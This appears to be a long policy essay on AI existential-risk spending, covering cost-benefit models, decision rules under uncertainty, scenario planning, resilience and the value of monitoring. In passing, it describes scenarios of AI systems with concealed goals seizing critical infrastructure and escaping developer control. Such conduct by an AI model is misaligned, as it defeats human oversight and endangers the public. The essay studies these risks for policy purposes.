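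If the whole cost is counted and the rest of the baseline is unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk over ten years exceeds about 2.4%. Some people expect a risk that high. Jones cites the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. On this model, anyone who expects a 5% risk within the next decade should want to spend 8.3% of GDP a year. Spending several percent of GDP can therefore still be justified after the correction, but only with a risk higher than 1%, some concern for people not yet born, or a better return on the money.

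The best budget also depends on timing. It is zero if the AI experts' 3% is spread evenly to 2100, but would be about 2.7% of GDP a year if all of that 3% fell within the next ten years.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002, in work on computer security, that under broad assumptions an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss it is trying to prevent. In Jones's baseline, the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spread over ten years, 37% of that is about 2.2% of GDP a year. By this rule, a government that accepts Jones's 1% risk and counts only people now alive shouldn't spend more than that on reducing the risk, however effective the spending is.

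### One budget for many possible worlds

Each run of Jones's simulations calculates the best budget for a world in which the risk and the effectiveness of spending are known. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which of those worlds it is in. The fact that the best budget is zero in 33.1% of runs therefore doesn't make a one-in-three case for spending nothing.

The single budget isn't among Jones's results, but his equation can be adapted to find it. Suppose ξ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.99, as in the simulations, with the period fixed at ten years. The other uncertain quantities simply multiply the benefit, so their averages are enough. The best single budget solves

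(1 − x)⁻² = 0.6 × E[αe^(−αx)]

where E means the average over all the possible values of ξ. That average is close to 10.1/(1 + 10x)², which gives an x of about 12% of GDP. A minister who *knew* that ξ was below 15% would spend nothing.

This 12% also falls to zero once all ten years' cost is counted, but the reasoning holds at higher risks. At a 2% risk, a minister who knew ξ would spend nothing in 57% of the possible worlds. The best single budget is still about 0.7% of GDP a year, because the money does so much good in some of the others.

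Uncertainty about the risk itself is easier to handle. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is, will on average prevent a tenth of the average risk. So for a one-off decision based on expected value, only the mean of an uncertain probability matters. (Its spread starts to matter if the government can learn more before it spends.)

This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the estimates are too unreliable to use, because an uncertain probability still has a mean. It also makes medians a poor guide. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave 12% or more, so their mean must have been at least 3.8%, even though their median was 3%.

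Jones's simulations draw the risk and the effectiveness of spending independently, but AI may be most dangerous in the worlds where safety research doesn't work. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the risk is 2% and a programme removes a twentieth of it. In the other, the risk is 0.2% and the programme removes half. The programme prevents 0.1 percentage points of risk in either world, but multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness gives 0.3 points, three times the correct figure. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is extreme largely because nobody knows how to fix it, so for someone who agrees with them, a very high probability is a weaker argument for research spending than it seems.

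### What a dollar buys

People argue much more about the probability of catastrophe than about how far a given sum would lower it, though the budget depends just as much on the second question. On Jones's valuation, a programme that costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years pays for itself if it lowers the risk by at least 0.083 percentage points, a twelfth of a 1% risk. At baseline effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points.

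That baseline is a guess. Shulman and Thornley expect a set of measures costing less than $400 billion, little more than 1% of one year's American GDP, to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about twenty times as much per dollar as Jones's baseline assumes. Their measures deal mostly with pandemics, where governments know more about what to buy, so both guesses could be about right.

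Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection AI safety research provides. Gan models a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. Without any protection, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers must halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if a company put all its computing power into safety research, and the regulator has at most 30 months. The regulator has to make both promises before anyone knows how productive the research will be, and if it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both.

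Some safety spending could increase the danger. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, which may speed up the next model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing power for safety research before knowing how well it works, unless the research also advances AI's capabilities. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asks how much risk each dollar removes, and observes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

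Jones's model can't represent a programme that raises the risk, because effectiveness in the model is never negative. Suppose a programme costing 1% of GDP a year has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 points over the decade and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.04 points, less than half of what would justify the cost. A government might do better with a smaller programme that is less likely to raise the risk.

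Spending alone may also not reduce the risk much. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known method is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, similarly doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of development. The main loss from slowing down would be AI's benefits, which could include longer lives. In earlier work that Jones summarises in the slides, even quite cautious people would accept a 25% chance of extinction for AI that halved death rates. A cost-benefit analysis of a slowdown therefore has to count the deaths it might cause as well as those it might prevent. Chevalier also warns that other countries might respond to American restraint by taking more risks themselves, which could undo some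 of the good.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would do harm and ignore its incentives. Gans thinks people would have no reason to threaten a system they find so valuable, so it would have no reason to kill them. These arguments may well lower the probability of extinction, but they would have to be nearly certain to eliminate it, and they don't cover Jones's other route to extinction, in which a person uses AI to make a virus.

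### More than one catastrophe

AI isn't the only thing that could kill most of humanity, so a government can't judge each danger in isolation. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work Jones draws on, showed in 2015 that a society shouldn't necessarily avert every catastrophe whose prevention would be worth the cost on its own. If ten dangers each took 5% of national income to prevent, any one programme might be worth its cost, but all ten together would take half of everyone's income. In Jones's model, people would then miss the last dollar four times as much as the first.

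This hardly matters at 1% of GDP, but it does at the double-digit shares in Jones's results. The value of preventing one danger also depends on the others. If there were a 20% chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone this decade anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe would save a fifth fewer lives in expectation. A finance ministry should therefore compare AI, pandemics and nuclear war together, and start with whichever programme saves the most lives per dollar.

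### Pascal's wager and infinite losses

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a slim chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that believing in God requires. But the same reasoning would justify paying almost any amount to anyone who told a frightening enough story.

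Jones's argument differs because it considers a 1% risk, which is much larger than many risks that governments regulate, and a finite loss. His model recommends no spending when the risk is small enough, as it does for the superforecasters' estimate.

In some economic models, however, the expected loss is infinite. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts from the fact that nobody has observed a world 10 or 20 degrees warmer than ours. Scientists have to estimate the chance of one from limited data, and their uncertainty about the model gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Weitzman combined this distribution with a standard formula in which losses grow without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected loss can then be infinite,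 in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot produce an answer. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail isn't enough to make the expected loss infinite. The result depends on whether losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. In one of Nordhaus's examples, each halving of consumption makes the loss 5.7 times as large but only 4 times less likely, so the expected loss grows without limit as worse disasters are included. In another, each halving makes the loss 2.8 times as large and 5.7 times less likely, so the expected loss is finite even though the tail is fat.

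Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroid, that asteroid is no reason to prefer one policy to another. The formula also implies, absurdly, that we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting us were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus still thinks extreme events can matter a great deal, and that analysts should check whether their advice changes as they include rarer ones.

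Weitzman avoided an infinite loss by putting a finite price on the end of civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life, and accepted that the answer would then depend heavily on that price. Jones does the same. His model can't produce an infinite loss, because a probability can't exceed 100% and each life has a fixed value. But the loss would again have no clear limit if the government also counted everyone who might live in the future, since nobody can say how many people that is.

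### A case that doesn't need the far future

Shulman and Thornley want to leave future generations out of the calculation. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many good lives. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic, but they think this argument could justify policies too extreme for a democratic government, such as cutting pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies, or paying scientists large salaries not to work on technologies that carry even a tiny risk. Voters would reject such policies, and many of them don't share the premise behind them.

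Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments undertake. They count a catastrophe as the death of at least 5 billion people, and use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. These imply that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of the three within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

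Shulman and Thornley's measures include vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. If these lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost now and receives the benefit only in ten years, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year. This reduces it to $646 billion, while the measures cost less than $400 billion. If only Americans who are already alive are counted, the discounted benefit is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

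The weak point is again the estimate of what the spending would achieve. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This modest claim is probably true of the package as a whole, but it is still a judgement. They have a second argument for the pandemic measures, though not for AI safety, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century and preventing even a fifth of them would cover the cost.

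But AI accounts for only a small part of the cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, about 0.03% of one year's American GDP. At their lowest value of life and highest discount rate, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.00085 percentage points. That is about 0.2% of the risk that the tournament's median AI expert expected per decade, and a little under 2% of what the median superforecaster expected. The two groups' estimates lead to very different views on spending several percent of GDP, but either could justify this smaller programme if a government believed the money would remove 2% of the risk.

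## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Licensing AI models or delaying their release would cost far more than Shulman and Thornley's programme for AI safety, so the case for either depends much more on whose estimate of the risk is right. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a policy when nobody can settle that question.

### Judging options by their worst outcomes

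Suppose a country would lose 1,000, in whatever unit, if a danger is real. Precautions cost 60 and prevent 80% of that loss. A government that acts loses 260 if the danger is real (the 60 it spent and the 200 it couldn't prevent) and 60 if it isn't. A government that waits loses 1,000 if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't.

Many people would appeal here to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But a government still has to work out which measures are cost-effective, and that normally depends on how likely the damage is. Stronger versions require anyone introducing a technology to prove first that it is safe.

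Two more precise rules don't use probabilities. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the government compares the worst outcome of each option. The worst loss is 260 from acting and 1,000 from waiting, so the government should act. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option in the same world. Waiting has a regret of 740 if the danger is real, and acting has a regret of 60 if it isn't. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which again means acting.

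To maximize expected value, the government should act only if the danger has more than a 7.5% chance of being real, because the precautions save 800 if it is real and cost 60 either way. Under maximin and minimax regret, it should act at any probability, even one in a billion. These two rules are useful when people can't agree on the probability, but much less useful when everyone agrees that it is tiny.

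Now add a third world, in which the danger isn't real and the precautions backfire, at a total cost of 1,060.

| | Danger is real | No danger | Precautions backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 260 | 60 | 1,060 |
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Acting now has a worse worst case (1,060 against 1,000 for waiting) and a larger maximum regret (1,060 against 740), so under both rules the government should wait. This result comes from adding a column to the table, without any new information about the danger.

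Precautions sometimes backfire. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) give a Cold War example in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. In 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it led to keeping nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental launch more likely. With AI, a country that holds back its own developers could let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead.

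An imaginative analyst can almost always think of another column, so somebody still has to judge which worlds are plausible enough to include.

### Testing a plan in many simulated futures

Researchers at RAND developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the plan that suits it best.

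One of the first users was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 it adopted a plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not consider climate change, and in 2007 RAND began helping the agency re-examine it.

Decision-makers start by setting out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. The agency's managers decided to count the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

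The analysts then simulated the plan up to 2030 under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The plan failed under about 120 of them.

Next, they looked for what the failures had in common. Only three of the six uncertain factors they had varied mattered, and only in one combination: rainfall declined by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The managers could then discuss what to do about this combination without having to agree on a climate forecast.

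Finally, the analysts revised the plan and ran it again. In one version, the agency would take the same actions at first but check every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set limit, and respond if it had. This reduced failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water early on, which reduced failures to 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have prevented nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out.

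A plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases doesn't necessarily have a 12.5% chance of failing, because nobody knows how likely each case is. The result still depends on which cases are chosen, as it did in the table, but here anyone can see the assumptions and ask for different ones. Counting failures also treats a plan that goes 21% over budget the same as one that bankrupts the agency. This may be acceptable for a water supplier, but an analysis of AI would have to record how bad each failure was.

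Most of the improvement came from committing to check and revise. This suits water planning because supply and demand change over years, but a review every five years would be far too slow for AI.

The same kind of revision helps in the two-option example. Suppose the government spends another 20 on monitoring, which lets it stop backfiring precautions once a quarter of the damage is done. It then loses 280 if the danger is real, 80 if there is no danger and 330 if the precautions backfire. Its worst case and its maximum regret are both 330, much lower than for either original option. But the rules are still as fragile as before. If someone adds a world in which the monitoring misses the damage, the worst case rises to 1,080, and under these rules the government should again wait.

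### What officials would have to believe

The method can also show which disagreements matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress promised to compensate them for losses from very large attacks if they resumed this coverage. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew that promise, and nobody could say how likely another large attack was.

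RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Lempert and colleagues report that two of the factors did most to determine whether the scheme would save taxpayers money. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 11 September. The other was how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the scheme would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. With almost any other assumption, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the scheme.

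So an argument that seemed to be about the probability of terrorism depended heavily on a question about politicians, which members of Congress were well placed to answer.

The two-option example can be treated in the same way. If p is the probability that the danger is real and q the probability that the precautions backfire, acting has the lower expected cost when

p > 7.5% + 1.25q

An official who puts the danger at 10% should therefore act only if the chance of backfiring is below 2%. Two officials who disagree completely about how likely the danger is may still both need to know more about the chance of backfiring, which is perhaps easier to investigate.

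### The model that AI policy lacks

Robust decision making depends on a model that calculates the consequences of a set of assumptions. Climate planners have several such models. In DICE, the best known, economic production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a higher temperature reduces economic output. Policymakers choose how far to cut emissions.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews the uncertainties in models that combine climate and the economy. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide will probably raise the temperature by between 2.5 and 4 degrees. Weitzman proposed a damage formula in which six degrees of warming would destroy half of economic output, far more than the DICE model implies. The structure of DICE is also uncertain, and its latest version has a new climate component. But researchers have expressed many of these disputes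 as different numbers or equations, so they can test a policy under each one and compare the results.

Nobody has a comparable model for AI. To simulate a law that required tests before release, analysts would need to know how many dangerous abilities the tests would catch, what developers would do after a failed test, how soon an untested rival would catch up, and how much harm would follow. Jones and Gan have modelled parts of this chain, but the numbers that matter most in their models are guesses or expert judgements. Even the effect of automation on productivity and growth needs more work, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which says some of the modelling is under way in the British government.

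Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would give officials better estimates of the losses, but not of how much a given law would reduce them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, so there are many options to test. A rough model could still help compare some of them if its users varied the uncertain numbers and checked whether the ranking changed. But if the model's assumptions about how policies affect harm are wrong, running it repeatedly won't correct them.

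### Five British futures

Without such models, governments mostly use written scenarios. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published five in June 2026.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little growth, job losses in a few sectors, and defences that contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Cheap, capable models spread widely, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
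| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom in which people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Many cognitive workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems with concealed goals gain control over critical infrastructure |

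The office first used this method in 2023, with more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty and added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

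The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that a department can add its own policy and consider how it would perform. For example, a retraining scheme designed for Slow Burn might be overwhelmed in Transformation Economy. The office gives no probabilities, but it warns that without government intervention AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm.

The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, culture or high costs could keep adoption low. A department that tested its plan against only these five scenarios wouldn't learn how the plan would perform if AI were highly capable but few organisations had adopted it. This is the missing column problem on a larger scale. Lempert (2020) argues more generally that scenarios should come from the analysis of a decision. Scenarios that experts write beforehand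 may have little to do with what the department has to decide.

### The trouble with imagined futures

Montgomery and Nelson worry that scenarios can distort their readers' judgment. Planners tend to fix on one scenario, even when they have several, and judge everything else against it. Frightening scenarios can make them forget to consider probability. Montgomery and Nelson blame the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction on the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. The doctrine, which is close to maximin in practice, led to a war over weapons that didn't exist.

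Detail is also misleading, because each event added to a story makes the whole story less likely, but readers often find a detailed story more believable. Take-Off includes AI that outperforms experts, American control over access to it, concealed goals, and AI control of critical systems. Even if each of these had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 6%.

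But the paper doesn't reject scenarios. Ignoring small probabilities is also dangerous. The FBI and the aviation authorities received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but failed to act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. An exercise can also be useful even if the event it simulates never happens. Dark Winter, a 2001 American exercise that simulated a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals couldn't handle a sudden rush of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash, problems that matter in any epidemic.

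Montgomery and Nelson also recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", without major technological disruptions or machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. This advice has aged badly, because a planner who followed it in 2020 would probably have excluded AI that could solve a Millennium Prize problem six years later. The planner would then have underestimated AI progress, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

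### Preparing for what a crisis would require

Dark Winter suggests that a government can use scenarios without predicting which will happen, by asking what it would need to be able to do in each. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They start with a failure in Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what people fear from AI.

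Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They also listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as cutting off a dangerous system's computing power. They rate each pairing of scenario and capability on whether the capability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what side effects it would have. A government can then apply any decision rule to the same ratings.

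In a pilot with 13 of the 65 capabilities, mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds up, governments could start on both before they agree about how much risk to accept. The ranking changed under a rule that counted only capabilities able to alter the course of a crisis decisively. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system met it in 32%.

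Only the scenarios that threatened human existence required the full set of containment measures, which cover computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had prepared ten of them might be little better off than one that had prepared none.

These are the research team's own ratings, with at most two people rating each capability, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the numbers as illustrations. They also recognise that giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral, because a type of emergency then counts for more if more of the chosen scenarios involve it. When the American government drew up 15 scenarios for national emergencies, 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed its list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks.

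### The case for resilience

Some measures are useful whatever causes the harm. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* introduces a guide that three researchers developed with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They advise governments to rely less on predicting harms and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to adapt. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) uses a related division of risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, which is common in national security. A hospital can find out whether its backups work (a vulnerability) and how long it could treat patients without computers (a consequence), even though it can't estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is (the threat).

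Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller case for resilience in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary measures, including bans on selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

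They object to keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands mainly because it won't work for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet controlling their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to prevent access would have to restrict those models, license new releases and perhaps limit what researchers may publish. It would also face the same demand with the next powerful technology. And if a technical breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, a country that had relied on restrictions would have no other defences.

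Narayanan and Kapoor point to encryption as a precedent. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages and investigated a programmer for releasing such software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. For years, anyone has also been able to get programs that find security flaws far faster than people can. Attackers could use them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

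For AI, they recommend helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find and fix security flaws, and paying people who report them. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs equipment, ingredients and practical skill. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

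Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge why governments haven't done more to build resilience. It requires money from legislatures and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies alone. This is a serious difficulty for their position, because a government that is too slow to secure its hospitals may have little more than plans when an attack comes. They reply that governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking in any case. But delaying a model's release by a few months could also help a lot if defenders used the time to fix flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restrictions might help in the short run.

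### When nothing is left to recover

Resilience means withstanding harm and adapting to it, which assumes that enough of society survives to adapt. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a consensus paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, warns of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI systems. If that happened, people might never get the chance to apply what they had learned.

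Resilience depends on surviving attacks and being able to study them, which is how computer security improved. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites before defenders caught up. But a country could halve the damage from every ordinary incident and still face a 1% chance each year of one it couldn't survive. Its chance of such an event over 20 years would still be about 18%.

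Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about misuse, and its best arguments apply less well to loss of control. DNA screening can stop a terrorist who has a dangerous model, because he still has to buy materials, but a system that escapes its developer's control may not depend on any one purchase that somebody can block. It also matters less that free models are only months behind the most advanced ones, since the danger might first appear inside the company with the most advanced system. A rule for the few companies building such systems could reduce that danger for a time, even if it did little about misuse.

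But extraordinary powers can do harm that is hard to reverse. A government that decides who may build and use powerful AI could use that authority to entrench itself. Mengesha and colleagues list concentration of power as one of their four kinds of crisis. A person applying maximin will want strong controls if they fear only runaway AI, and none if they fear only a state with too much power. If they fear both, they can't use maximin to choose unless they can say which outcome is worse.

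### Measures that hold up at low and high estimates

A more promising approach is to look for measures that someone with a low estimate of the risk would accept and that would still do some good if the high estimate were right. Whether that person would accept a measure depends heavily on its cost. In the two-option example, precautions that cost 60 were worthwhile only if the danger had more than a 7.5% chance of being real. A measure that cost 1 and averted 30% of the loss would be worthwhile at anything above about 0.33%, which is just below the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. If the measure also saved 1 by preventing ordinary crime, it would recover its cost even without a catastrophe.

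The table applies this test to some of the measures under discussion. The entries are judgements, since nobody has a model that could calculate them.

| Measure | If the risk is low | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing security flaws in hospitals and power grids | Prevents ordinary cybercrime | Limits damage from attacks, but may not stop a system that has escaped control |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Makes any biological attack harder | Blocks one route to catastrophe |
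| Naming in advance who leads in each kind of AI crisis | Costs little | Saves time when hours may matter |
| Preparing the legal and technical means to cut off computing power | Modest cost, with some danger of abuse | One of the few measures that might help after a loss of control |
| Licensing every powerful model | Large cost to companies and users | May prevent or delay the worst outcomes |
| Relying on resilience alone | Does well | Leaves nothing to fall back on if recovery is impossible |

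The first three measures do fairly well in both columns. Mengesha and colleagues consider naming a lead institution roughly budget-neutral, and suggest checking beforehand that officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. The fourth does better than it might seem to, because preparing to use a power is much less burdensome than using it. A parliament could require court approval for each use and set an expiry date, which should make the power acceptable to more people who think the risk is low.

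Compulsory testing before release is harder to classify. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for it for the most advanced models, along with more investment in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing a fairly mild intervention, since it could give defenders time to prepare. If the tests find nothing, they will have cost money and caused some delay. If they find something dangerous, officials have to decide whether to block the release, and people with low and high estimates of the risk will disagree about how much evidence is needed to block it.

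## What near-term monitoring is worth

Model tests, incident reports, surveys of AI use and other near-term monitoring are worth paying for only if the results might change what somebody does. In decision theory, a signal's value of information is the most it is worth paying for. It equals the expected loss from the best choice a government can make without the signal, minus the expected loss if the government chooses after seeing it.

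If every possible result would lead to the same choice, the value is zero, however interesting the results are.

### An alarm that is sometimes wrong

In the two-option example, a country loses 1,000 if a danger is real. Precautions cost 60 and avert 80% of that loss, so they are worth taking if the danger has more than a 7.5% chance of being real. Suppose the government can also consult a monitor before it decides. The monitor raises an alarm in time to act in 70% of cases where the danger is real, and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where it is not.

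Consider an official who puts the danger at 5%. Without the monitor, the official should wait and accept an expected loss of 50, because acting would mean an expected loss of 70. To see what the monitor adds, imagine 1,000 countries in the same position. In 50 of them the danger is real, and 35 of those get an alarm. Of the 950 safe countries, 95 get a false alarm. So after an alarm the danger has a 35 in 130 chance of being real, or about 27%, and the official should act. After silence the chance is 15 in 870, or about 1.7%, and the official should wait. (This way of revising a probability is Bayes' rule.)

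The 130 countries that get an alarm each lose 60 to precautions. The 35 of them that are in danger each lose another 200 that precautions can't prevent, and the 15 endangered countries that get no alarm each lose 1,000. The average loss across all 1,000 countries is 29.8, compared with 50 without the monitor, so the monitor is worth 20.2. An error-free monitor would be worth 37.

If p is the probability of danger, the monitor is worth 524p − 6 to someone who would otherwise wait, and 54 − 276p to someone who would otherwise act. Where either formula is negative, the monitor is worth nothing to that person. The last column of the table assumes the alarm comes late, so acting on it averts only 40% of the loss.

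| Probability of danger | Best choice without the monitor | Value of the monitor | Value if the alarm comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | Wait | 4.5 | 0 |
| 5% | Wait | 20.2 | 6.2 |
| 7.5% | Either | 33.3 | 12.3 |
| 15% | Act | 12.6 | 0 |
| 25% | Act | 0 | 0 |

An official who puts the probability at 5% and another who puts it at 15% disagree about whether to act today. But if the monitor costs 10, both should want to buy it and wait for the result. People who disagree about a probability can therefore sometimes agree on monitoring.

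This agreement has limits. Someone who puts the probability of danger below about 1.1% wouldn't act even after an alarm, and someone who puts it above about 19.6% would act even without one. A better monitor would widen this range. Cutting false alarms to 1% of safe cases would make it useful to more sceptics, down to those who put the probability at about 0.12%. Catching 95% of real dangers instead of 70% would make it useful to more people who are already worried, up to those who put the probability at 59%.

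### Looking for signals that would change minds

Nobody knows whether such a monitor for extinction risk exists. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters about what would change their minds. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. The interviewers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

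McCaslin and colleagues turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria and asked for quick forecasts to narrow the list. Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then answered a shortlist more carefully. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened. The team used these answers to calculate how much each person expected to learn, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

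The superforecasters' best question resolving by 2030 scored 3.55%. It asks whether AI systems will be shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. If this happened, the superforecasters would multiply their estimates of the chance of extinction by about 13 on average. But someone who would react that strongly can't give the event more than about a 1 in 13 chance without contradicting themselves, because their estimate of extinction should then already be higher. The score also depends heavily on one person with a strong opinion.

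Even so, the shortlisted questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The Metaculus question comparing a machine with graduate students on a two-hour exam scored 0.14%.

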